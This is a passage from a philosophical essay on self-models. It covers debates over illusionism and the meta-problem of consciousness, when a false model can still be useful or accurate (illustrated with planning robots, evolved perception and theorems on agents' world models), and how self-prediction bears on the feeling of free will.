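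Chalmers replies that a belief about experience is different from a disposition to say or judge certain things. A solution to the meta-problem would explain the disposition, but he thinks the belief partly consists of the experience it is about. When I think that red looks like *this*, on his view, the redness is part of the thought, so no explanation of the belief can be independent of experience. He also denies that a belief about experience needs the right kind of cause to be justified. He argues that people are directly acquainted with their experience, and that a causal explanation that leaves experience out doesn't take that acquaintance away.

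Neither reply is likely to persuade a doubter. Rey's machine could give both in the same words, and it would be wrong if it has no experience. Chalmers can say that his case differs from the machine's because he really is acquainted with his experience, but the doubter questions whether anyone is acquainted with experience in this way.

His other, better reply concerns the word "independent". Physicists could in principle explain my belief that there is a table in front of me by describing particles, light and neurons, without using the word "table". This doesn't debunk my belief, because some of those particles make up the table, so the explanation depends on the table without mentioning it. Similarly, consciousness would be independent of the explanation in the damaging sense only if it neither caused nor made up any part of the process that produces our reports, and solving the meta-problem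 wouldn't show that.

As with Graziano's argument about Bob, materialists have the easier answer, because for them the explanation may include the experience under another name. The answer is harder for a realist who thinks that experience isn't physical, because the physical causes of speech appear to be enough without it. Chalmers prefers to say that experience carries out some of the steps in the process that physics describes from outside. On this view, physicists correctly describe what those steps do, and the steps are experiences.

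Even so, Chalmers admits to some discomfort. Many non-materialists believe that the same brain processes could have occurred without any experience. People would then have said exactly the same things about their experience and been wrong, so it looks like luck that they are right. It also looks like luck that the processes that make them complain of pain don't come with pleasure. An illusionist can argue that this would be too great a coincidence, and that people's intuitions about experience are therefore false. Chalmers quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, who mocks the idea of philosophy papers on consciousness that are right only through "a separate and additional miracle".

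A realist could remove the luck by showing that only experience could play this part in the brain. Chalmers mentions Hedda Hassel Mørch's suggestion that some causal powers are experiential by nature, so that a pain couldn't have the effects it has without hurting. This would answer Yudkowsky, but it is only the outline of a theory so far. Chalmers says that realists still need to explain how experience and the production of reports are bound together.

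Solving the meta-problem may not settle the dispute. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White argues that each of the main positions on consciousness can account for what people say about it, and that we can't choose between the accounts without already assuming one of the positions. David Papineau is more hopeful. He agrees with Chalmers that explaining the intuitions is the key to understanding consciousness, but he thinks orthodox physicalism already explains them naturally, without denying that experience exists. White's conclusion seems right about explanations that work equally well, but it would be less convincing if one position predicted something about people's reports that the others didn't.

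### An illusion that is unusually hard to doubt

People find it almost absurd to call consciousness an illusion. Searle wrote of Dennett's position that "surely no sane person could deny the existence of feelings", and other philosophers have been equally blunt. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, says that illusionists must explain this reaction, in addition to solving Frankish's illusion problem. He calls this the illusion meta-problem, which is to explain why it is so hard to believe that experiences have no felt qualities.

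The obvious explanation for why it is hard to deny experience is that the brain produces a very strong belief in it. Graziano compares this to Newton's announcement that white light was a mixture of colours, which people resisted because the visual system represents white as simple. Kammerer thinks the comparison fails. He is also extremely confident that he has two hands, and he can easily understand how he could be wrong, since he might be dreaming or hallucinating. But when he tries to suppose that he only seems to see his friend's red dress as red, the seeming already looks like the experience he is trying to deny. He argues that a stronger belief wouldn't explain why he can make sense of being wrong about his hands but not about his experience.

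Kammerer considers a more sophisticated explanation of why illusionism is hard to accept, based on an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the eighteenth century, people couldn't describe a specific way for physical space to violate Euclid's geometry, because nobody had worked out an alternative. Perhaps we are in the same position about consciousness and will find illusionism easier to accept when we have a better theory. Kammerer replies that people could still grasp in a general way that space might not be as it appeared. Kant, for example, argued that Euclidean space belongs to how things appear to us and that we have no reason to ascribe it to things in themselves. Illusionism, by contrast, puzzles people even when it is stated that vaguely.

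Kammerer suspects that the resistance to illusionism comes from the intuition that, for experience, there is no difference between appearance and reality. Searle and Strawson treat this intuition as an insight. An illusionist has to treat it as part of the illusion and explain how the brain produces it. Kammerer believes that some version of illusionism can do this. Such a version could predict that people would find it absurd, so their finding it absurd would no longer count against it. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer (2019) argues that illusionist theories still don't solve the problem.

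For now, this gives realists a modest advantage, since they can simply say that illusionism sounds absurd because it denies something obvious. The advantage would be larger if everyone shared the reaction, but Kammerer's evidence is only his own reaction and that of other philosophers. Chalmers noted in 2018 that psychologists had done surprisingly little research on these intuitions in other people. He cites a study in which Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that ordinary people were much more willing to say that a robot could see red than that it could feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that people outside philosophy don't group the two as "experiences", though Chalmers disputes their interpretation.

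### The premise about pain

Since people's intuitions are so much clearer about pain than about colour, it makes sense that Chalmers uses pain in his own argument against illusionism:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

Chalmers models his argument against illusionism on G. E. Moore's attempt to prove that there is an external world by pointing to his hands. Some illusionists would reply that people do feel pain, in the sense that their brains register damage and try to stop it. Chalmers thinks they should not give this reply, because that isn't the sense in which it is obvious that people feel pain. He says that if he were an illusionist, he would deny that anyone ever feels pain.

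An illusionist can answer that his theory predicts Chalmers's certainty, so the certainty is no evidence against it. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself. He isn't making a mistake in reasoning, though his reply looks stubborn and he concedes that the illusionist has the more interesting side of the exchange. If pains do have felt qualities, a person with toothache has the pain as evidence, which is better than his own testimony that he has it. But he can't show that evidence to anyone else, and if illusionism is true, he would be just as sure that he had it.

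The choice is whether to accept that people sometimes feel pain, in a sense that involves more than their brains registering damage, acting to stop it and representing them as hurting. Anyone who rejects this has to believe that the worst toothache they ever had consisted entirely of those three processes. Anyone who accepts it must reject McDermott's and Frankish's accounts of sensations. They must also answer the debunking argument, and their best hope is to deny that our reports have an explanation independent of experience.

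## What makes a model accurate when it is not true

McDermott, Frankish, and Chrisley and Sloman disagree partly about two general questions: what an attribution means, and what in the system has to match it. A robot that only has to predict how long it will take to do a job is an easier place to start than pain or colour, because so much else about pain and colour is in dispute.

### A planner with the wrong curve

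The robot plans for t seconds before each job. According to its self-model, the job itself will then take 10 + 36/(1 + t) seconds, where the 10 stands for work that no plan can shorten. In fact the job takes 10 + 25/(1 + t) seconds, so the robot overrates what planning does for it. Adding the planning time gives these totals, in seconds:

| Planning time | Total the robot expects | True total |
|---|---|---|
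| 3 | 22.00 | 19.25 |
| 4 | 21.20 | 19.00 |
| 5 | 21.00 | 19.17 |
| 6 | 21.14 | 19.57 |

The robot plans for 5 seconds because it expects that to give the lowest total. Planning for 4 seconds would have been best, but the mistake adds only 0.17 seconds to the total, less than 1 per cent. The true total hardly changes near its lowest point, so a planner can be quite wrong about itself and still stop planning at nearly the right time.

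Suppose someone asks the robot whether it can finish within 20 seconds. It expects to take 21, so it says no, although it would have finished with most of a second to spare. If the person then gives the job to another machine, the robot loses the whole job because of the same false belief.

A second robot believes that its jobs take 14 + 25/(1 + t) seconds. It expects a total of 23 seconds when the truth is 19, a bigger error than the first robot's, yet it still plans for the optimal 4 seconds. It overestimates how long jobs take, but it is right about how much time each extra second of planning saves, and the choice of when to stop planning depends only on those savings. A third robot has noticed only that its jobs usually take about 19 seconds. It answers the question about the deadline correctly, but it can't work out how long to plan, and if it didn't plan at all, the job would take 35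 seconds.

Minsky would rightly say each robot has a good model for some questions and a bad one for others, but this doesn't explain why a false model works where it does. Philosophers have several accounts of what a model has to get right.

### Correspondence and structure

The most demanding standard is correspondence, or literal truth. By this standard, the first robot's self-model is inaccurate because the number in it should be 25. The standard is attractive because its verdict doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But it also counts a self-model as inaccurate whether the number in it is 25.1 or 2,500. We can also rank errors by size, but size alone won't explain why the second robot plans better than the first even though it is further off about its totals.

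A second standard is whether the model preserves structure, meaning that relations among its parts match relations in the system. The first robot's model does well by this standard. It correctly shows that more planning always shortens the job and that each second helps less than the one before. It also gets the proportions right, since on both curves the first second of planning halves the part of the job that planning can shorten. Its only error is one of scale. It makes every saving 1.44 times too large, which matters when the robot has to weigh the savings against the seconds it spends planning. The second robot's model gets the savings right but has the wrong starting point. Each robot can answer the questions that depend only on relations its model preserves.

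McDermott's colour robot is accurate in this way. It can be right about which colours are alike without representing anything about the filter values that make them alike.

However, if we can pair the parts of any two things however we like, we can find the structure of a chess game even in a warming stone. The usual remedy is to count only the relations that the system itself uses, as the planner uses the difference between one total and the next. Even then, structure doesn't determine what a model is about. The curve 10 + 25/(1 + t) might also describe how soaking beans shortens their cooking time. It is about the robot's planning because of how the robot acquired it and uses it.

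### Falsehoods that scientists keep

Scientists often use models that they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no room and didn't attract one another. It predicts the pressure in a car tyre very well. But it also implies that steam will never condense, because molecules that don't attract one another would never gather into drops.

Such assumptions are called idealizations. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that many of them aren't defects. She calls them "felicitous falsehoods", which help people understand a subject by drawing attention to features the model shares with it. Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), thinks that scientists will keep using idealizations rather than replace them. In her account, scientists look for causal patterns in a world too complicated to take in at once, and they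 can find a pattern more easily by representing a thing as if it lacked whatever would obscure that pattern.

A self-model could be false in this harmless way. An engineer worried about hasty robots might deliberately put 36 in the planner because it would make the robot plan a little longer than necessary.

But the engineer knows that the number is false and roughly where it will mislead. If a customer asked him about a 20-second deadline, he would look up the real figures. The robot can't, because it takes 36 to be a fact about how it works. On Elgin's account, scientists accept an idealization for a purpose without believing it, whereas an agent with what Metzinger calls a transparent self-model doesn't realise it has a model to accept or reject. So idealization is a good account of how a neuroscientist might talk about "the self", but a less good one of how the rest of us do.

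### Apples after Eden

The fourth standard was designed for experience. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, Chalmers imagines a garden where people had direct contact with objects and their qualities, without a chain of light waves and nerve signals in between. When an apple looked red there, it was "gloriously, perfectly, and primitively red", with the very quality that people found in their experience of it.

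Scientists have found a causal chain from the apple to our experience of it, and nothing at the apple's end resembles the redness we seem to see. If an experience of red is right only when the apple has the perfect redness of Chalmers's Eden, all our experiences of red are wrong. But the apple does have a property that plays the role of perfect redness, because it normally causes people to have experiences of red. Chalmers calls an experience imperfectly veridical if the object lacks the perfect property but has one that plays its role.

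An experience can still be mistaken by this standard. A white wall under a red lamp looks red but has neither perfect redness nor the ordinary property that usually makes things look red. So the experience of the wall, unlike that of the apple, is wrong even by the lower standard. When people ask whether something is really red, they usually want to know whether it is like the apple or like the wall.

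Suppose we judge self-models the same way. Byrnes was applying the standard of Eden when he concluded that nothing corresponds to the Active Self. But the planning he describes does lead people to act, so it plays much of the Active Self's role, and the concept might meet the lower standard.

Chalmers wouldn't apply the lower standard to felt qualities, since he thinks our experiences really have them, whether or not apples do. Someone who rejects such qualities could apply it. She could say that a person who thinks his sensation has a simple felt redness is imperfectly right, because a complicated brain state lets him pick out tomatoes and makes him talk about how they look. Frankish could agree and point out that "imperfectly right" describes what he calls an illusion.

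They would still disagree about how much of the role the substitute has to play. The role of redness on apples is modest, and a surface that reflects the right light can fill it. Luck has a more demanding role, and nothing about a gambler fills it. Whether a brain state can fill the role of a felt quality depends on whether being felt is part of that role, which the realist asserts and this kind of materialist denies.

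### What the robot means by "tired"

All four standards compare what a self-model attributes to an agent with what the agent actually has, so they need an account of what the model attributes. A hypothetical warehouse robot runs off a mains cable. Its self-model includes a symbol, TIRED, which switches on whenever its motors pass 80 degrees. The rest of the self-model treats TIRED as a sign that the robot is near the end of an internal store of energy, which work drains and rest refills. When TIRED comes on, the robot announces that it is running low on energy and sits down for ten minutes. The robot has no such store, but its motors are hot and they cool while it rests.

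Tracking theories hold that a symbol means what it reliably responds to, or what its function is to respond to. Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan developed the best-known versions. In the simplest version, TIRED means that the motors are hot. The robot's motors are hot, so its attribution is true.

According to descriptive theories, a symbol means whatever fits the description its user associates with it. On these theories, TIRED means that an internal store of energy has run low. The attribution is false, as it was on every other occasion, although the robot is the same as in the last paragraph. On both theories, the robot can use its self-model to decide when to stop work, but the model would mislead anyone deciding whether to give the robot a fan or a bigger battery.

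The dispute about sensations is similar. A tracking theorist can tell Frankish that if introspection regularly responds to a physical property of my visual state, then it represents that property, and does so correctly. Chrisley and Sloman's comparison with gold relies on a similar idea. Frankish can call felt redness an illusion only if what introspection represents depends more on the description it gives than on what causes it.

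Neither kind of theory can easily explain meaning on its own. If all meaning came from description, we would need to explain how "store" and "empty" got their meanings, and any further descriptions would need the same explanation. Some symbols presumably have to connect with the world directly. But if meaning were only tracking, it would be hard to say what is wrong with the robot's request for a bigger battery.

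### Wrong every time

Tracking theories can explain some errors. If the robot's heat sensor sticks, TIRED will come on while the motors are cold, and the robot will be wrong because the symbol's normal cause, hot motors, is absent. These theories have more trouble with an error that happens every time under normal conditions. The symbol then always has its normal cause, so the theories seem to provide no basis for calling it wrong.

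Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, makes this a main objection to tracking theories. Her example is colour. Objects may not have the properties that our colour experiences represent them as having. If they don't, those experiences misrepresent the world in the same way every time. She argues only that this is a real possibility, and that a theory of meaning shouldn't be able to rule it out in advance. But if an experience of red automatically means whatever surface property causes it, we can conclude that ripe tomatoes have the property it represents without examining one.

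Her objection is easily adapted to the self-model. Illusionism is the claim that introspection reliably misrepresents. A tracking theory might make that claim false by definition, but a definition doesn't seem enough to settle a question about the mind.

In *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, Marc Artiga defends teleosemantics, the kind of tracking theory that appeals to a symbol's biological function. He argues that it can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that its failure to accommodate the rest isn't objectionable, and that it leaves the question of colour open. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) replies that she and Artiga agree that teleosemantics can't handle some cases, which she calls clean cases, but they disagree about whether it should.

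The planner gives some support to Mendelovici. Suppose it makes the same mistake about every similar job, predicting "21 seconds" whenever, and only when, the true total will be 19.17. On the crudest tracking theory, its "21 seconds" would mean 19.17 seconds, and it would never be wrong. But the robot compares its prediction with a 20-second deadline from an ordinary clock and refuses a job it could have finished. The comparison makes sense only if the robot's 21 is one more than the clock's 20. So the symbol gets its meaning partly from what the robot does with it, and by that meaning the robot is reliably wrong. A more careful tracking theorist could accept this by saying that the function of the robot's number symbols is to match clock time.

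TIRED is less clear, because the robot compares it with very little. As long as the robot only rests and resumes work, nothing it does shows that TIRED means an energy store rather than hot motors. Once it asks for a bigger battery, we have a reason to say that it is mistaken. Felt redness is harder still. The way people sort and compare colours fits the view that they are responding correctly to a property of their own visual processing. The behaviour that doesn't fit is mostly talk, such as insisting that the quality is simple and couldn't be physical. As with Graziano's attention schema, it is unclear whether this talk reveals what introspection represents or only what people conclude from it.

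There may be no single answer. Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, distinguishes objective from subjective representation and argues that tracking theories might explain objective representation but at least need supplementing to explain subjective representation. If he is right, an attribution could have two contents, and McDermott and Frankish could each be right about one of them.

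### The frog and the salty pool

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection favours useful perception, and that useful perception will almost always differ from the truth, perhaps even about space and time. His argument challenges one reason to expect self-models to be true, which is that false beliefs get their owners into trouble.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain Hoffman's argument in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or not salty enough. Suppose the frog has only four percepts to cover all levels of salt. An accurate frog would use one for very fresh water, one for slightly salty water, and so on up the scale. Hoffman's frog would use one percept for all the best pools and another for all the useless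 ones, whether too fresh or too salty. The second frog wastes no percepts on differences that don't affect its eggs, so it should leave more descendants.

Hoffman and his colleagues tested this in simulations where agents foraged for resources with different payoffs. Each agent began with a random scheme for turning resources into percepts, and those that gathered the most were most likely to reproduce. After many generations, most agents had schemes that tracked payoff, and truthful schemes had nearly died out.

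The winners may not have been wrong about anything. If the frog's percept means "good for eggs", then it is true of every pool that is good for eggs, and it isn't about salt. An article on the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* page similarly objects that our inability to detect X-rays is a limit on perception, not a reason to call it false. A tracking theorist would go further and say Hoffman has shown that evolved perception is about payoffs and represents them rather well. Hoffman's conclusion that perception misleads us requires Mendelovici's possibility, in which percepts have a content of their own, such as the solid, coloured objects we seem to see, and the world fails to match it.

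In a different reply, Berke and colleagues accept that selection depends only on fitness, but point out that the simulations gave each agent a single goal. Suppose the frog also eats fly larvae, and the best larvae live in fresh water. A frog that sees very fresh and very salty pools as the same will keep hunting in the wrong places.

Suppose fresh pools contain larvae 80 per cent of the time and salty ones 20 per cent, and the frog meets both equally often. If it can tell them apart, it can guess right 80 per cent of the time by expecting larvae only in the fresh ones. Otherwise, it will be right half the time, however it guesses.

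Hoffman could answer that a percept might follow the average payoff over all the frog's goals. Berke and colleagues reply that an animal never acts on an average, because at any moment it is either hungry or ready to lay eggs. They also stress that perception is inflexible. A stick looks the same whether you want firewood or a weapon, so one fixed set of percepts has to serve every goal. In their simulations, the distinction between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

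The argument depends on that inflexibility. An animal that could switch to a new set of percepts for each goal could go on ignoring the truth. Minsky thought that people have several self-models and choose among them, so parts of the self-model may be free to stay false. A man can think of himself as fearless when he asks for a pay rise and as cautious when he chooses a pension. But the felt look of red stays the same whether he is picking fruit or stopping at traffic lights, and by Berke and colleagues' reasoning, a fixed attribution with so many uses ought to carry information accurate enough for all of them.

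"Accurate" here means that different percepts go with different levels of salt. The percepts don't have to resemble salt or, according to *Perceptual Precision*, get the amounts right. The paper argues that inaccuracy is widespread in ordinary vision and that perception succeeds when it lets us tell apart the properties most useful for action. If slopes of 4 and 6 degrees looked like slopes of 15 and 25, a tired walker would find it easier to choose the gentler path, but someone building a wheelchair ramp by eye would be worse off.

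### What a capable agent has to get right

Computer scientists have recently proved versions of the claim that flexible agents need accurate models. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an earlier attempt to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem would count even a controller that does the same thing in every situation as a model. They prove a more definite result about agents that can pursue many goals, each with many steps.

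In their proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose a robot is about to push a stiff door 20 times. Before it starts, it must use its first action to bet either that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times. If the door opens on 35 per cent of pushes, a robot that always takes the better bet will choose "more than k" for every k up to 6, and "at most k" from 7 upwards. The observer can infer from these choices, without looking inside the robot, that it treats the chance of the door opening as roughly one in three. By making similar offers about every action in every situation, the observer can reconstruct how the robot's whole environment behaves.

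The robot doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues show that if it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, at goals of up to n steps, then its choices fix the probability p of any such event to within

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent does half as well as the best possible one, its choices on 101-step goals determine the probability of an event to within 0.1 when that probability is one half, and its choices on 401-step goals determine it to within 0.05. For an event with a probability of 1 in 100, the margin at 101 steps is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen. People are often poor judges of how they would behave in a fire, perhaps partly because fires are rare.

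Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needn't have any such model.

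Later papers relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average. Nayebi also generalizes the point about the frog, proving that an agent that remembers two different pasts as the same will make mistakes whenever those pasts call for opposite and fairly confident bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) concludes that if nobody tells the agent which task it faces, its knowledge of the world must be in its memory.

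These theorems also apply to part of the self-model. Whether a push opens the door depends on the robot's arm as much as on the door, so a robot that bets well on the outcome must account for its own strength. The theorems also explain why the planner did well with a false curve. It only had to decide when to stop planning. It would have needed a better estimate if customers had offered it jobs with deadlines of 19, 19.5, 20 and 20.5 seconds and it had lost money by refusing those it could have finished. Nayebi shows something similar about probabilities. An agent that always bets correctly on whether an event is more likely than not can still be wrong about how likely it is. But if it must also choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with many different odds, and chooses well, its estimate must be close.

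Richens and colleagues prove that the information is in the agent's choices, but the agent may not use it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Their result also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent succeeds. If we assume only that it acts consistently with its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

The agent's goals matter too. In Cifuentes's version, they concern the real state of the world, which the agent may be unable to see, so it can reach a goal without noticing. He points out that if the goals concerned only the agent's observations, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A warehouse robot whose only goal was to keep TIRED switched off would need to predict that symbol but could know nothing about its motors. Similarly, someone who mostly wants to feel in control of his life has less need to be right about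 it than someone who has to keep promises.

Nayebi proves that an agent can know exactly what each action tends to lead to and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently on one occasion. A robot may have learned that pushing a door opens it 35 per cent of the time and pulling opens it 60 per cent of the time. If it pushes and the door stays shut, it can't tell from these figures whether pulling would have opened it that time. The man who regrets his cruel remark is also making a claim about what would have happened on one occasion, and he could be wrong even if he is generally good with people.

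Nayebi's most relevant result for felt qualities is that if two agents do nearly perfectly on the same tasks, and neither remembers more than the tasks require, their memories must draw the same distinctions. They can draw them with different internal states, because one agent's memory can be a relabelled version of the other's without any difference in performance on those tasks. McDermott's two colour robots, one with its first and third filter values swapped, are related in this way. Selection and training could push both robots towards an accurate account of which colours are alike, but not towards being right about a quality that plays no part in any task.

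## Free will: modelling one's own choice as open

A planner has to know what each of its possible actions would lead to, but it doesn't need to know in advance which one it will take. McDermott thinks it can't know this, and that this inability explains why people believe in free will. One step in his argument is mistaken, and correcting it changes what it means to believe that one's choices are open.

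### The robot beside the bomb

A robot stands next to a bomb with a lit fuse. In its causal model of the room, B stands for the bomb and R for the robot. The robot has no plans to move, so when it runs the model forward, B explodes and R is destroyed. But the robot has a standing order to drop its current plan and look for a better one whenever the model predicts damage. So it rolls out of the room, and its prediction turns out to be false.

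To an observer, this is an ordinary chain of causes. The robot sees the fuse, the model produces a prediction, and the prediction triggers a new plan. McDermott argues that the robot can't represent the whole chain in its model, because one link is the model's own prediction. The model would have to include a complete model of itself, which he calls incoherent. If the robot tried to predict its decision in advance by simulating R on a faster processor, the simulation would reach the point where R looks for a faster processor. If it read through R's program instead, it would come to the line that tells R to read through R's program. The most it can conclude is that R will be destroyed if it stays and will survive if it leaves, which is enough to make it leave.

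So the robot has to model itself differently from everything else in the room. It can treat the bomb's behaviour as caused, but when it predicts its own actions it must mark R, its symbol for itself, as exempt from causal laws. McDermott says this is the "must" of rational design, because a planner that took its next action as already fixed would have no use for its predictions. He defines a system as having free will if and only if it makes decisions using causal models in which its symbol for itself carries this exemption. People qualify, and he thinks many other mammals probably do too. In some animals the exemption may be only a blind spot that stops the question of causes from coming up.

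On this definition, people can lose their free will. A man who has fallen out of an aeroplane without a parachute can debate whether to go up or down, but he knows the debate has no effect. An alcoholic who has decided to drink every previous morning may come to see deciding as an empty ritual. He then sees his next drink like his next breath, as something he can put off for only so long. McDermott says this man has lost his freedom by ceasing to believe in it, even if he was wrong to think he was helpless.

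### Minsky's empty place

Minsky had explained the same conviction differently. He observed that people feel no urge to ascribe a will to a machine they thoroughly understand. When a man considers his own mind, he recognises rules in some areas but not in others. He could attribute the others to chance, but he dislikes being at the mercy of chance as much as being governed by rules. Minsky conjectured that this dislike begins as a child's defence against compulsion, which people later extend inappropriately to scientific laws. So the man adds a third area to his self-model and calls it the will. It contains no information, because whenever he notices a regularity in it, he moves it to the area for rules.

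The two accounts make different predictions about someone who gets to know herself better. A woman might realise that she has ordered soup at the same café every Friday for ten years. On Minsky's account, she should now see her order as following a rule and stop crediting it to her will. On McDermott's account, she will have to treat the order as open again next Friday, because she won't get soup just by predicting that she will order it. McDermott seems right about this, since people can know their habits very well and still think that what they order is up to them. Minsky's account better explains why she might be annoyed if the waiter brought the soup before she asked for it.

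Minsky and McDermott also explain different beliefs. Minsky, like Byrnes in his essay on the Active Self, explains why people believe that something inside them makes their choices, whereas McDermott's robot needs only a marker on a symbol.

### A program that contains itself

McDermott is wrong that a complete self-model is incoherent. Minsky's self-describing Turing machine has one, and a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how this is possible. Kleene's recursion theorem implies that, for anything a program can do with a text, some program does it with its own full text. The trick also works in English:

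Write out the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write out the next sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who obeys the first sentence will reproduce both. The text uses the same words once as an instruction and once as material to be copied, so it doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of itself, with a still smaller copy inside that.

The robot could therefore store its entire program, including the line that makes it read its program, and read that line without any problem. But if it tries to find out what it will do by running the program to the end, and what it will do depends on the result, the run can't finish because it needs its own result first.

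A simple deterministic machine can make every prediction it receives false. It has a lamp and a slot for predictions. If someone inserts the prediction "on", the lamp stays off, and if someone inserts "off", it comes on. A bystander can still correctly say what the lamp will do in each case. If a subroutine replaces the slot, works out what the lamp will do and passes its answer to the same switch, any answer it gives will be wrong. It can avoid error only by failing to answer in time. This is true even if the machine stores a perfect description of itself, including the subroutine. So even an agent with a complete self-model can't always predict its choice before making it if it is free to act against the prediction.

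Doyle (2022) suggests in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability* that the best criterion for free will is the ability to do something that Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with unlimited powers of prediction, doesn't expect. The lamp example suggests that this criterion needs some qualification. A simple switch can do the opposite of what the demon predicts if the demon has to announce its prediction, but not if the demon can keep it secret.

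McDermott's robot resembles the lamp more than he mentions. With only its standing order to guide it, the robot leaves if it predicts destruction, but if it somehow predicted that it would be safe, it would stay and the bomb would destroy it. Unlike the lamp, the robot can plan to roll away, run the model again with that plan, predict that it will survive, and find no reason to change anything. It then knows what it will do. Akman describes the exemption as a way to avoid an infinite regress, but here the regress stops after the second run, and the robot needs the exemption only until it has a plan it can keep.

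### Predictions an agent could believe

In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), Donald MacKay, a British physicist who became a brain researcher, imagined a super-scientist who knows everything about your brain and writes down what you are about to do. If he is forecasting your breathing, he can allow for your excitement at reading the forecast, so that it stays true after you read it. But he can't do this for the part of your brain that will store the forecast, because he would have to describe that part as already changed by a description it hasn't received yet.

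MacKay concluded that a scientist's forecast of your decision may be correct as long as he keeps it to himself, but you would be wrong to believe it, since believing it would make it out of date. He called the decision "logically indeterminate" for you. You would be right to believe that you have a decision to make and that it won't get made unless you make it.

In the discussion afterwards, a Major Hume brought up a man who chooses prunes out of cussedness if someone tells him he will choose porridge. The scientist could say "porridge" and privately write down "prunes". MacKay replied that the private forecast would fail too if the man saw it.

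This is right about contrary people, but most people aren't contrary about what they eat for breakfast. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, objects that a forecast might already account for the effect of announcing it. For example, a suggestible man might eat 100 grams of porridge plus half of whatever amount the scientist tells him he will eat. He eats 150 grams if told 100, but if told 200 he eats 200, and the forecast is true even though he believed it. A man who always goes along with what he is told would make either "porridge" or "prunes" true, though then the scientist has more or less chosen his breakfast for him. So whether an agent could correctly believe a forecast of its own choice depends on how it reacts to forecasts, and MacKay was wrong to treat this as a matter of logic that applies to everyone.

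MacKay also held that the person deciding isn't ignorant of anything, because there is no truth for him to be ignorant of. Fink disagrees, citing the philosopher John Watkins, who defended conditional predictions. "He will choose porridge if nobody tells him so" can be true for everyone. Even the contrary man can read and believe it, but he can't use it to find out what he will choose, because reading it breaks the condition. Fink concludes that the openness of a choice is a kind of ignorance, which the agent needs only while he is deliberating. He allows that someone who has learned the outcome could put it out of his mind for a while and go back to weighing his reasons, though he admits this sounds "a little schizophrenic".

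### How long self-prediction takes

The physicist Seth Lloyd tries to prove that agents must be ignorant of their own decisions. The argument of Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, uses a table with a row for every possible decision-maker and a column for every yes-or-no question. The top corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
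| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **yes** |

Reversing each answer on the table's diagonal gives no, yes, no. A decider that answered this way would differ from decider 1 on question 1, from decider 2 on question 2, and so on, so it couldn't be in any row. But if a program could fill in every cell of the table, it could easily be turned into this contrary decider, which would then have to be in the table. So no such program can exist. Alan Turing proved in much the same way that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

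Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd gives a second version of the argument that includes them. He counts no decision by the deadline as a no, so a dog that hasn't decided to flee by then has to fight. If a general method could always predict a decision before the decider's deadline, the contrary decider could meet its deadline too, which leads to the same contradiction. Any general method of predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves, and Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself.

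The word "sometimes" limits what this proves. The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for all deciders and all questions, but a particular decision may still be easy to predict. Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant in Santa Fe where he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chiles rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, and he could have known too if he had thought about his previous lunches. The theorem therefore can't be what made his choice feel open.

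Not knowing the outcome isn't enough to make something feel like a choice, either. Someone checking by hand whether a six-digit number is prime doesn't know the answer until she has done the work, and she may have no quicker way to find out. But she doesn't feel that the answer is up to her, because it doesn't depend on what she wants.

This causes trouble for the test in Lloyd's title, which has four questions that a system asks itself. Do I make decisions? Do I make them by a process that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behaviour, at least partly? Can I predict my decisions? Lloyd thinks anything that can truthfully answer yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails, but he thinks a computer's operating system might pass, because it allots memory to itself and other programs and has to run its algorithms to find out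 how much each one gets. A program that tested numbers for primality and kept a model of its own progress would seem to pass too, but it is hard to see why it would think of its verdicts as free.

### The five-and-ten problem

Ignorance may not be the only reason to treat one's own action as open. An agent can choose badly if it treats its action as just another fact to deduce. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent knows its own program and chooses by looking for proofs of what it would get from each action.

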